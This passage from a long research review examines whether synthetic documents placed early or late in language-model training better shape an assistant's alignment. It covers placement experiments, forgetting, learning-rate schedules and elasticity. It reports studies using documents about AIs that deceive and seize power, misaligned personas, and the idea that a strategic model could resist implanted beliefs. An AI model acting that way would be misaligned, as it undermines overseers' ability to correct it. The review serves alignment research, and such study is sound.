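### What the early documents added

The throughout and midtraining-only models were trained on the same synthetic documents in midtraining. The main difference is the 5 billion tokens of documents in the throughout model's pretraining, so comparing the two models gives the best available estimate of the effect of early documents.

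With aligned documents, the early tokens made the base model slightly worse, raising its rate from 6.0 to 9.2 per cent, but made the finished assistant much better, lowering its rate from 24.2 to 13.2 per cent. Taken alone, this would be good evidence that early training has a lasting effect that a test of the base model doesn't detect.

The results for the misaligned documents count against that interpretation. Five billion early tokens about AIs that deceive people and seize power also lowered the finished assistant's misalignment rate, from 44.6 to 26.9 per cent, a larger improvement than the aligned documents produced. Some of the aligned-throughout model's success may therefore not come from the good conduct in its documents.

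One possible cause is a difference between pretraining runs. The control, the midtraining-only models and the continued-pretraining models on unfiltered data all came from a single run, while the throughout models needed their own runs, with the web text in a different order. Another possibility is that early exposure to AI conduct in general, good or bad, changes how a model responds to post-training.

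At each placement, the difference between the aligned and misaligned models' misalignment rates shows how much it matters whether the AIs in the documents behave well or badly. Taking the difference removes much of the effect of what the models have in common.

| Placement | Difference before post-training | Difference after | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 41.6 points | 13.7 points | 33% |
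| Midtraining only | 61.2 points | 20.4 points | 33% |
| Continued pretraining | 72.6 points | 30.5 points | 42% |

By this measure, late documents had the stronger influence on the finished assistant as well as on the base model. On both sets of questions and under all four prompts, the difference after post-training was largest when the documents were added during continued pretraining and smallest when they were spread throughout training. If the concern is that a model will imitate the characters it reads about in fiction, these results give more reason to watch which documents are added shortly before post-training. If the aim is only the lowest misalignment rate, spreading aligned documents throughout training did about as well or slightly better.

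### Why placement may not be the cause

The models given synthetic documents throughout had eleven times as much synthetic text as the others, and we can't correct for this by assuming that more text has a stronger effect. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of synthetic text between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens. Misalignment was lowest at 300 million tokens and higher again at 1.8 billion. Their documents described AIs that misbehave only in a special training mode, and a large quantity of them may have taught the misbehaviour better than its restriction to that mode. Documents about AIs that always behave well might not have this problem.

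Comparing midtraining with continued pretraining is fairer, since both used the same 500 million tokens, the same peak learning rate and the same schedule, falling to zero. The average synthetic token therefore changed the parameters at about the same rate in each stage. But midtraining spread the documents over about 12,000 training steps, where they made up 1% of tokens, while continued pretraining packed them into about 240 steps, where they made up half. This concentration may change what the model learns. In the midtraining-only model, each document was also followed by an average of 25 billion more tokens of midtraining. The better result for continued pretraining with aligned documents could come from the concentration, the smaller amount of later text, or both.

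The continued-pretraining models also lack an exact control. They trained on a billion more tokens than the control did, half replayed and half synthetic, and an exact control would have had the extra training without the synthetic half. The extra training can't explain the main effect in the base models, because it would have had to lower the misalignment rate to 0.9 per cent with one set of documents and raise it to 73.5 per cent with the other. But it could explain a difference of a few points after post-training, and the throughout and continued-pretraining models are only a few points apart.

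Tice and colleagues trained each model once because a full run cost about $35,000 and they couldn't afford to repeat the runs with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. Their error bars cover variation across the eight forms of the questions, but not between training runs. An earlier version of the study gives some idea of how much such results can vary. The post announcing it reported that misaligned documents in midtraining raised the base model's rate from 41 to 61 per cent, and the finished assistant's from 46 to 60. The retained share was therefore 70 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the same placement in the later version. The two versions used different collections of documents, so chance may not be the only reason for the difference, but a difference that large is a reason not to rely on the second digit of these shares.

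The test is also narrow. The models chose between two written options without having to carry either one out, and the documents closely matched the article questions.

The models had no reinforcement learning, which now takes up a large part of post-training at the leading laboratories. OpenAI has since tried documents of this kind before reinforcement learning on a larger model. Even more thorough ordinary training might reduce the documents' effect. The Allen Institute's own Olmo 3 7B, which had more than ten times as much pretraining, picked the misaligned action on 15.2 per cent of the article questions with plain instructions, the same rate as the model that had aligned documents in continued pretraining.

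All three placements come before post-training, so the experiment can't show whether the effects of stories added afterward would last longer or fade faster.

### Order or content

Tice and colleagues claimed in the first online version of their paper that benign fine-tuning moved assistants back towards what they had learned before post-training, but they have since withdrawn that result. When that version appeared, Fabien Roger, a researcher they thank in the paper, asked whether the apparent durability of the aligned models came from the order of the training data or from its content.

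To test this, Roger proposed taking an ordinary model, pretrained without filtering or synthetic documents, and training it on exactly the same number and kind of aligned documents before the usual post-training and further fine-tuning. If the alignment lasted just as well, introducing the documents early would have added little to its durability. He put the chance of a similar result at 50 per cent, and guessed that content mattered more than order.

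One of the authors replied that they wanted to study exactly this, including how much data each stage needs, and gave two reasons for preferring an early placement. Further training often damages a model's abilities, so developers may want to keep the last steps of training for subjects such as coding and mathematics. A model that enters post-training with good habits might also be less likely to settle into a misaligned character that only pretends to be aligned. The first reason concerns preserving abilities and the second is a conjecture about how goals form, so neither is evidence that the effects of early documents last longer.

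The continued-pretraining model in the February 2026 paper is close to Roger's experiment, apart from the replayed text, and its results support much of his guess. An ordinary model with 500 million tokens of documents added at the end finished within 2 points of one that had 5.5 billion tokens of them throughout its training. Placement did matter for the aligned documents, which left a misalignment rate of 24.2 per cent when added during midtraining and 15.2 per cent when added after it. It made almost no difference for the misaligned documents, with rates of 44.6 and 45.7 per cent.

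The argument that adding documents late reduces ability more than adding them throughout also looks weaker in the later results, at least when a full round of post-training follows. On seven tests of ability, the control averaged 0.49, the model given aligned documents throughout averaged 0.45, and the two models given them later each averaged 0.47. Tice and colleagues caution that the different order of the web text may account for some of the throughout model's lower score.

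*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on synthetic documents, suggests that documents learned last may have a stronger effect, but also that mixing them throughout pretraining might have worked better.

### What Geodesic did next

In mid-2026 Geodesic Research announced that it was moving away from full pretraining runs. One reason it gave was that "midtraining can do the job". Midtraining lets it start from larger models that other organisations have already trained. The leading laboratories had also told it that they could adopt changes to midtraining more easily than changes to pretraining.

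The placement results support this decision only if "midtraining" includes continued pretraining, the short run that comes after it. In the finished assistants, documents mixed into midtraining itself did worst of the three placements, while documents added during continued pretraining came close to those inserted throughout. Geodesic's later practice resembles continued pretraining. Kyle O'Brien, a co-author of both papers, describes the order of its experiments as general midtraining, then synthetic documents, then supervised fine-tuning. In the study of the special training mode, O'Brien and colleagues used the same half-and-half mix as before, training a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents and 300 million replayed tokens.

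That study found late documents could still shape what a much larger model learned from post-training. After fine-tuning on harmful advice, the model gave misaligned responses on 17 per cent of a broad set of tests, compared with 41 per cent for a model given the same fine-tuning prompts but no such documents. The benefit was inconsistent in a 30-billion-parameter model and mixed in a 550-billion-parameter one, so the method may need adjusting for each size. O'Brien and colleagues used only one placement.

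Midtraining is also becoming more like post-training. O'Brien notes that much of the midtraining data for Olmo models already resembles the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. Such a model may therefore have begun to learn an assistant's habits by the time it sees documents inserted "before post-training", unlike the models in the placement experiment, which were midtrained mostly on ordinary text.

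Geodesic is now asking how well a good starting point withstands long reinforcement learning. Edward James Young, a researcher there, describes a project that compares several ways of preparing a model for that stage. The group no longer plans to train models from scratch, so someone else will probably have to do a second run with the documents inserted throughout, or a first run with them in pretraining alone.

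## The argument that late data counts for more

Geodesic's reasons for adding documents late were mostly practical. There is also a theoretical case for late placement, and it is easy to state.

1. Every training step changes parameters that earlier steps have already set, so it partly overwrites what the model learned from earlier text.
2. The text that a model saw last has had the fewest later steps to overwrite it.
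3. The last documents therefore have the most influence on how the model behaves.

If this is right, a developer who wants stories to shape an assistant should add them as late as possible. Tice and colleagues measured larger effects in base models after late insertion, which seems to support the argument. The other evidence comes from exam questions, mathematics, code and web text, not stories.

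### When new training undoes old learning

Researchers call it *catastrophic forgetting* when a neural network loses earlier learning during later training. Whether this happens depends on gradients. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts a text. Its *gradient* gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. A training step moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

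Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, derive what a small step on new material does to material the model already knows. Write g_old and g_new for the two gradients and η for the learning rate:

change in the old loss ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

The dot means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. Suppose a model has two parameters and a learning rate of 0.01, and the gradient for a story about an AI admitting a mistake is (2, −1).

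- A news article has the gradient (−1, 1). The product is −3, so training on the article raises the loss on the story by 0.03, and the model forgets a little of it.
- A recipe has the gradient (1, 2). The product is 0, so the story is unaffected.
- An essay on honesty has the gradient (1, −1). The product is 3, so the model gets better at predicting the story without seeing it again.

Later text overwrites the effect of earlier text only if it changes the same parameters in the opposite direction. If a model has trained on a story in which an assistant admits its mistakes, a long run of training on computer code might weaken the story's effect less than a short run on conversations in which the assistant never admits one.

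The formula holds for one small step, but both gradients change over thousands of steps. Under the formula, the model also forgets nothing it has learned perfectly, because the gradient on that material is zero. Real steps are large enough to cause some forgetting even then.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They asked each model questions from four multiple-choice tests, trained it on the questions it got wrong, and counted how many of the others it no longer answered correctly. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned 127 new answers and forgot 193 old ones, or 17.5 per cent of those it had known. Across the models and tests, the share forgotten ranged from under 2 per cent to almost half.

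The forgetting was concentrated where the formula predicts. Among the old questions whose gradients conflicted with the new ones, the same Qwen model forgot 36 per cent of the third with the strongest conflict and 1 per cent of the third with the weakest. Most of the other comparisons gave similar results, although one model forgot the two groups of medical questions at nearly the same rate. Yang and colleagues also calculated the conflict for each parameter separately. When they froze every parameter whose update would have harmed the old answers, the Qwen model learned 189 new answers and forgot none of the old ones. This method required access to all the old questions, which a developer rarely has, but it shows that a model can learn new answers without forgetting old ones.

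The choice of later data also matters. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on one task after another. When the model reached a set of medical exam questions, its score on school mathematics problems fell by 32.5 points to 44.1 per cent. When it was trained instead on examples selected for their moderate gradients, its mathematics score finished at 61.8 per cent.

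Some forgetting may affect a model's ability to produce particular words rather than its conduct. A language model has a row of numbers for every token, called its output embedding, which helps determine how likely the model is to produce that token. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that forgetting was concentrated in the rows for tokens that rarely occur in the new text. Adjusting training to target this problem removed between 39 and 68 per cent of the forgetting in seven of their eight settings; the eighth was unstable. Nobody has tested whether the same happens with stories, but if it does, a model might forget the unusual names of robots and starships, and so lose its ability to retell a plot, while keeping a habit that it can express in ordinary words.

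### A trace of recency

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, give direct evidence that a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt, reflect how recently it learned something. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with meaningless strings, divided the strings into six groups, and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions and answers about one group after another. Afterwards they recorded the model's activations for questions about each string.

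The average activations for the six groups lay along a line in the order of training. A *linear probe*, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, could distinguish strings in the first group from strings in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, even on strings it had not been trained on. When the researchers trained the model on one of the groups again, that group moved to the most recent end of the line. The probes still worked after the researchers balanced the groups for the model's confidence and several other statistics, so greater confidence about recent material could not alone explain the signal.

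This gives the case for late data only limited support. The probe detects when a name appeared in training, and a model could carry that information without giving recent material more weight in its answers. After further fine-tuning, a model could identify which of two stages a string came from with about 80 per cent accuracy, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not claim that models ordinarily use this information. They also worked with small models, artificial facts and fine-tuning, so it remains open whether the same signal would appear for a character in a model's midtraining data.

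Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model for another 30 passes on all six groups mixed together, so nothing in the training required it to tell them apart. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63 per cent but stayed above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They suggest that training may exert no pressure to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with its objective. A story's effect might survive for the same reason, whether the story came early or late in training.

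If models did use the signal, it could even weaken the effect of late stories. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the possibility that a strategic model could recognise beliefs implanted together late in training and resist them.

### Why the learning rate matters as much as the position

The case for late data assumes that each document changes the model by about the same amount, but the learning rate varies greatly over training. These are the schedules that Tice and colleagues used:

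| Stage | Peak learning rate | Course after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | cosine curve down to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Midtraining | 2.25 × 10⁻⁴ | cosine curve down to 0 |
| Continued pretraining | 2.25 × 10⁻⁴ | cosine curve down to 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | cosine curve down to 0 |
| Preference optimisation | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | straight line down |

The documents in continued pretraining were well placed to change the model, because the learning rate had just jumped from zero back to 2.25 × 10⁻⁴ and the updates were large. Compared with that rate, the peak in the next stage was about a third as high, and the peak in preference optimisation was 225 times lower. If the same documents had come later, at the learning rate of preference optimisation, they would probably have changed very little.

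Larger steps alone can't explain why late documents had the bigger effect in base models. The average learning rate was about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ in continued pretraining, so it was slightly higher for the average early document. The amount of later training differed far more. The sum of the learning rates over all the steps after a document roughly indicates how far later training can move the parameters. This sum is about 5.3 for a document halfway through pretraining and about 0.16 for one in continued pretraining. The difference is consistent with later training overwriting the effect of early documents, although the late documents were also far more concentrated.

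Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, put the two influences into one formula. It applies to AdamW, the usual *optimiser* (the rule that turns gradients into steps). AdamW also shrinks all parameters slightly at each step, by a proportion equal to the learning rate times a constant λ. The final parameters are then a weighted sum of all the updates, and in a run of T steps the weight of update i is

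c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_{i+1} λ) × (1 − η_{i+2} λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

The leading factor, η_i λ, is the size of the update when it is applied, and the other factors are the shrinkage from every later step. The last update always has the largest weight if the learning rate is constant, as the argument for late data requires, but it has no weight if the learning rate falls to zero.

Suppose a run has 10,000 steps and ηλ starts at 0.001. If the rate stays constant, an update from the middle of the run has 0.7 per cent of the weight of the last one. If the rate falls linearly to zero, updates about 68 per cent of the way through have the greatest weight, and those made 1 per cent before the end have a twentieth of that weight. Even this formula leaves out the conflict between gradients. Bergsma and colleagues found that they also had to discount early updates, because the parameters that suit a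 given batch of text drift during training.

They tested the consequences by training ten 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens each. The same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text appeared in a different tenth of each model's run. The learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70 per cent of the steps. The models that predicted code best had trained on the code-rich text before the drop. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that models overfitted to the end of their training data when the learning rate stayed constant or fell only tenfold, but not when it fell to zero.

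In an extreme case, Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model retained almost nothing from the last material it was trained on. Meta added the training problems of a school mathematics test at the very end of training and reported strong gains on that test for its 8-billion-parameter model but none for the 405-billion-parameter one. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final phase covered about 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million. That is roughly three steps, with a learning rate that started at 8 × 10⁻⁷ and fell to zero.

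*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) provides the clearest test, because it kept the data fixed and changed only the learning rate. Its main experiments continued training a 630-million-parameter model for 21 billion tokens, with 2.1 billion tokens of mathematical text in one setting. When the learning rate fell throughout, the model predicted mathematical text better if the mathematics was introduced earlier and mixed with web text than if it was all saved for the end, but with a constant learning rate, saving it for the end was best. In all 19 sets of runs that varied when the rate began to fall, the best results came from keeping the rate high for most of the period in which the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only over the last 10 to 40 per cent.

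*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller comparison with a similar result. More curated data in the last tenth of training raised test scores when the learning rate stayed constant until that tenth and then fell. With a cosine schedule, the kind Tice and colleagues used, the same data lowered scores slightly. The report conjectures that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for the model to adapt to the new material.

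All these experiments measured prediction or test scores, and the timing of data may affect behaviour differently. But they suggest that stories added in the final steps of a cosine schedule may have less effect than they would anywhere else in the run.

### Lasting through the next stage

Even if the learning rate is favourable and the effect of the last documents has faded least by the end of base training, whether that effect lasts still depends on the training that follows.

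A test given immediately after a model reads a story may overstate the story's lasting effect. Whatever remains of an early story's effect has already survived training on hundreds of billions of tokens, so it is probably the part that ordinary text doesn't erase. Some of a recent story's effect may be just as durable, but some may disappear within the first thousand steps of post-training, and the test measures both together.

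Developers face a similar problem with a model's abilities. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) observes that they usually choose the learning-rate schedule that performs best at the end of each training stage. It cites recent findings that a model that performs better after pretraining does not necessarily perform better after fine-tuning.

A toy model makes the point precisely. Let E be the size of the stories' effect, in points of misalignment rate, after T billion tokens of later training:

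E(T) = s + (A − s)e^(−kT)

Here A is the effect when the count begins, s is its floor, and k sets how quickly it approaches that floor. Because the curve is exponential, the count can begin at any moment, with A as the effect measured at that moment. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the count begins at the end of base training and k is 0.5 for both placements. The effect of the early stories has already faded to 16 points, with a floor of 12. The late stories have an effect of 40 points, with a floor of 6.

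| Later training | Effect of early stories | Effect of late stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 points | 40.0 points |
| 1 billion tokens | 14.4 | 26.6 |
| 2 billion tokens | 13.5 | 18.5 |
| 4 billion tokens | 12.5 | 10.6 |
| 8 billion tokens | 12.1 | 6.6 |

In tests of the base models, late stories have two and a half times the effect of early ones. But after about 3.2 billion tokens of further training, the early stories have the larger effect.

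This reversal depends on the choice of floors. If both placements had the same floor and the same k, the late stories would always stay ahead, though by less and less. For early stories to overtake them, the late effect must either have a lower floor or fade faster. The argument for late data concerns only A, so it rules out neither possibility. *Elasticity*, the claimed tendency of a fine-tuned model to move back towards what it learned in pretraining, would be one reason to expect a higher floor for early stories.

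Real effects may not follow such a simple curve. Tice and colleagues tested their models every 2,000 steps during midtraining. The model trained throughout on documents about misaligned AIs became much less misaligned over the first 2,000 of these steps, even though the documents' share of the text stayed the same. They found no obvious explanation. A simple account of recency would have predicted little change, since the model was still training on those documents.

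Two measurements also aren't enough to determine the floor. With aligned documents in continued pretraining, the effect fell from 43.8 points before post-training to 19.7 after it, which included about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning. These figures fit a floor of zero if k is about 0.2, and they fit a floor of 19 equally well if k is about 0.9. After another 4 billion tokens of similar training, the effect would be about 9 points in the first case and about 19 in the second.

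Tice and colleagues trained some of their finished assistants further, on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. The misalignment rates generally stayed where post-training had left them. This is some evidence that the effects last, but code may have little to do with the conduct in the documents. The run was also too short to show much fading. Even if the effect in the model given aligned documents throughout had been fading towards zero at the rate implied by its two earlier measurements, it would have lost only about 2 of its 21.7 points during the run.

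## The argument that early data goes deeper

If the effect of early stories fades to a higher floor, those stories could shape the finished assistant more than late ones do, even though late stories have the larger effect at first. The usual reason for expecting this is that early data "goes deeper", a phrase that can stand for three separate claims:

- A model's later learning builds on the representations it formed early. A representation is the pattern of internal activity with which a model encodes something, such as whether a passage describes a crime.
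- Post-training makes an assistant out of characters the model already knows, and early data decides which characters those are.
- A fine-tuned model drifts back towards what it learned in pretraining.

Each of these could be true without the others. For example, a model might use what it learned from early stories in all its later learning but never drift back towards behaving like their characters.

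### What later learning builds on

The claim about representations has two premises. The first is that training changes a model in small steps from its current state, so reusing an existing representation is easier than forming a new one. The second is that the longer a representation has existed, the more of the model's other abilities depend on it, so later training can't change it without making many other predictions worse. If both are right, a model that learned early to tell honest machines from treacherous ones would still use that distinction when it learned to be an assistant. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites a related finding by Hong and colleagues (2024), that fine-tuning mostly changes a model's later layers and leaves its more fundamental representations unchanged.

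Researchers tried to shape models' behaviour during pretraining before they studied stories about AI. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made models of about 100 million parameters less toxic than fine-tuning did. Later projects filtered out or rewrote harmful documents in the pretraining data from the first token. Sam and colleagues asked whether starting later would be better.

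They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using three kinds of safety data:

- harmful web pages that a language model had rewritten to keep the facts and explain the danger
- conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request
- harmful text with a warning tag scattered through it

One model received the safety data from the start, another after 20 per cent of pretraining and a third after 60 per cent. The second and third models trained only on text without harmful content until then, and a fourth trained on such text throughout. Sam and colleagues also trained a set of models without the tag. The safety data included no fiction about AI.

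The warning tag makes possible a decoding method called SafeBeam. Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. In ordinary decoding, the model draws each token at random from the ten most probable. With SafeBeam, it generates ten continuations in parallel and discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next.

Sam and colleagues tested the models with harmful requests straight after pretraining, after instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning that here included some refusals), and after further benign fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. The table shows which starting point led to the fewest harmful answers.

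| Model tested | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | about 20% | 0% |

The bottom entry for ordinary decoding is uncertain because Sam and colleagues put the best starting point at about 20 per cent in their discussion of the results, 0 or 20 per cent in the figure caption, and 20 to 60 per cent in the abstract.

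Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell safe from unsafe web text by the activations in each model's final layer. The earlier the safety data started, the better the probes could separate the two, especially in models trained with the tag. This is direct evidence that early data shapes representations. But under ordinary decoding, the models with the clearest separation were not the safest. The early start helped most when SafeBeam made explicit use of the distinction. But when they added text strings they had optimised to make each model comply, SafeBeam held up better in the models whose safety data started at 20 or 60 per cent.

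They suggest that a model may need to learn language and general knowledge before it can connect safety data to stable concepts, and that very early safety data may teach only shallow rules. If so, safety data would have the deepest effect when introduced after the earliest stage of training.

A later start also meant less safety data. The model that started at 20 per cent had it for four fifths of pretraining, and the one that started at 60 per cent had it for two fifths. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer, so timing must matter as well. This doesn't follow, because a moderate amount might work best whenever it is introduced. O'Brien and colleagues found that a moderate amount of their own documents worked best when the placement was fixed. Also, every model that received safety data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining, so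 the experiment can't show how well the effects of early safety data last when a model then trains on ordinary text alone.

Even if early stories about treacherous machines shape a model's representations, they might make the finished assistant behave better, because a model with a clear representation of treachery may be easier to train away from it. Tice and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why their model trained throughout on misaligned documents finished with a lower misalignment rate than the control. They cite earlier work in which extra examples of undesirable behaviour early in training made that behaviour easier to target in post-training. The results of Sam and colleagues are compatible with this, since the base model that had seen no harmful content was the least safe under ordinary decoding.

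### Which character becomes the assistant

The claim about characters comes from the *persona selection model*, which Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. Knowing who is speaking makes text easier to predict, so a model learns in pretraining to simulate many speakers. Post-training then builds the assistant from these speakers, and the assistant inherits their values.

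This alone doesn't favour early placement, since a suitable character could first appear in the last week of base training. The argument also depends on the premise that a character who appears throughout pretraining, in many contexts, is more fully formed or easier to select than one who appears only at the end.

Minder and colleagues tested this premise by inserting short comments into about a tenth of their pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant reflects in the first person on the text so far, in light of a written list of values. The comments average 53 tokens and total about 2.7 billion. The training data for one 3-billion-parameter model included them throughout its 500 billion tokens, while the data for another included them only in midtraining, here the final stretch, when the learning rate falls. Both models learned to predict the same comments and the same other text,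 so the comparison avoids the difference in amount that complicates the results of Tice and colleagues. Both then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations in the assistant's voice.

The model trained with comments throughout followed the listed values more closely and made better choices in moral dilemmas that the comments had not been written to cover. In one dilemma, an AI finds that the results of a trial of a life-saving drug are fabricated, and it can report this or keep quiet so that patients can still get the drug. The model with late comments chose the risky option about as often as models without comments, and 19 percentage points more often than the model with comments throughout. Between two smaller models, trained on 100 billion tokens, the difference was only about 4 points. Late comments worked as well as comments throughout, or better, at helping the model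 resist *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

This is the best evidence that late data can't always replace early data, but it comes from comments and may not apply to stories. The special marker that introduced each comment later introduced the assistant's answers, which gave the model a direct link between the character and its own role that a novel about a loyal robot wouldn't provide. The benefit also shrank when the conversations in post-training didn't match the character in the comments. And the model trained with comments throughout kept receiving them until the end of base training, so its advantage supports spreading documents out but doesn't show what early documents do alone.

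Late documents can also influence which character a model adopts. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) took other organisations' base models and continued training them on synthetic documents about dispatchers who choose ships for trade routes. The dispatchers follow a charter of rules in one set of documents and maximise profit in the other. After instruction tuning, the researchers trained the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive lead to the same choice, so the examples gave no reason to prefer either.

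Baines and colleagues then tested the models on cases where the two motives conflict. Their largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter in 90 per cent of cases if trained on the charter documents, and chose profit in 92 per cent if trained on the profit documents. The documents determined which motive the model learned from ambiguous examples, even though the documents came after the original pretraining.

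That influence was easy to undo. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that clearly favoured profit, the charter-trained model followed the charter in only 13 per cent of cases. A few tens of thousands of tokens had outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. In conversation, the model could still recite the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. A character present throughout pretraining might have been harder to override, but Baines and colleagues didn't test one.

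### Elasticity and the compression argument

The claim about drift rests mainly on *Language Models Resist Alignment*, by Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), who introduced the term *elasticity*. They distinguish *resistance*, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour during fine-tuning, from *rebound*, its tendency to return quickly to that behaviour when later fine-tuning works against the earlier fine-tuning. They formally define a model as elastic if a simple procedure and a dataset much smaller than the one used for alignment can return it close to its original state.

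In their theoretical argument, they treat a language model as a compressor of data. A model that predicts text well can store it in little space, because a token it gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to record, while a token it gave a probability of 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict better is therefore the same as training it to compress better. But a model has limited capacity and can't compress everything perfectly. When it has to compress several datasets together, it does best overall by fitting the combined data, in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size.

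Suppose AIs admit their mistakes in 10 per cent of 990 pretraining documents and in all 10 alignment documents. They then do so in (99 + 10) / 1,000 = 10.9 per cent of the combined documents. The alignment documents would hardly affect a compressor fitted to the whole collection.

Ji and colleagues then ask what happens when a small third dataset joins the other two. Their main theorem is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), with k = |D₁| / |D₂|

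Here D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ is the alignment data, and γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses each of them. l is the size of the third dataset relative to the alignment data, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". Compression gets worse for both, but about k times as fast for the alignment data. For Olmo 3, k would be about 130. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair puts the same force on both springs, and the weaker one stretches further.

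The theorem is a poor guide to placement because it ignores the order of the data. It assumes that the model compresses all the data jointly, whereas a real model trains on one dataset after another. After fine-tuning on the ten alignment documents, a real model would probably admit its mistakes far more often than 10.9 per cent of the time. In the theorem, the pretraining data is protected by its size, but a set of stories would be too small to have that protection. Even 5 billion tokens of them would make up only one per cent of a 500-billion-token run. If the stories conflicted with the rest of the pretraining text, they would count as a small dataset themselves and would be among the first things the model lost. At most, the argument gives a reason to expect that a model will keep what most of its pretraining text has in common.

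### The experiments on drift

Ji and colleagues tested resistance by comparing how hard it is to move a model forwards and backwards along the same training path. They fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters, on a dataset split into three equal parts and saved a copy after each. Then they trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones, and vice versa. They did this with general instructions, questions that test truthfulness, and safety data, which gave 27 comparisons.

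The training loss was lower in the backward direction every time, by amounts ranging from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to nearly a third (0.2268 against 0.3229). But the two directions used different answers as training text, and some of the difference may exist only because the earlier copies wrote answers that are easier to predict.

To test rebound, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers. The models with the most positive training scored highest at first, but their scores fell faster once the negative training began and ended up lower. The decline then slowed and levelled off. Across three model sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the initial drop was steeper in larger models. It was also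 steeper in copies of a small model with more pretraining, over a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

A model trained on negative reviews will write more negative reviews whether or not it is elastic, so the fall itself is little evidence of elasticity. More surprisingly, the fall was faster in models with more positive training. Part of this could be an ordinary effect of gradients. The more probability a model gives to positive text, the worse it predicts a negative review, and the larger its first updates will be. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* similarly argues that the examples furthest from an aligned model's predictions do most to push it back towards its pretrained behaviour. But gradients don't obviously explain why the models with more positive training also finished lower.

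*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar rebound in base models that were fine-tuned for varying numbers of steps and then trained in the reverse direction. The models returned quickly to their baseline, however long the original fine-tuning had lasted.

None of these experiments taught a model the same behaviour in pretraining and in fine-tuning to see which version lasted longer. Ji and colleagues showed that training in the opposite direction undoes fine-tuning quickly, but they acknowledge that they couldn't afford to test elasticity across the whole course of pretraining and alignment. *Alignment midtraining for animals* therefore overstates their result when it says they found that behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust than behaviour learned in fine-tuning.

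### Two benign fine-tuning tests with opposite results

Benign fine-tuning on code and mathematics is a fairer test of drift, because neither subject pushes a model towards good or bad conduct. If the model still returns to its old misalignment rate, something other than the new data must be the cause. Tice and colleagues ran this test twice and got conflicting results.

In their December 2025 write-up, they reported training finished assistants on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python problems. The control and the model trained on misaligned documents largely lost what they had gained from post-training and returned to the misalignment rates of their base models. The filtered model and the model trained on aligned documents improved, which the researchers attributed to a return to those models' better starting points. They presented these results as the first evidence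 of elasticity with realistic alignment data. The results implied that ordinary later training would strengthen the effect of stories about trustworthy machines.

The run in the February 2026 paper used new models and six times as many tokens. The rates generally held steady, whatever the models had seen in pretraining. Tice and colleagues reported no evidence of elasticity in this set-up.

| | December 2025 | February 2026 |
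|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents written | about 560,000 (1 billion tokens) | 14.9 million (11 billion tokens) |
| Placement in the main models | midtraining | pretraining and midtraining |
| Other training text of the main aligned model | most discussion of AI removed | unfiltered |
| Benign fine-tuning | about 120 million tokens | 728 million tokens |
| Result | return to base-model rates | no general return |

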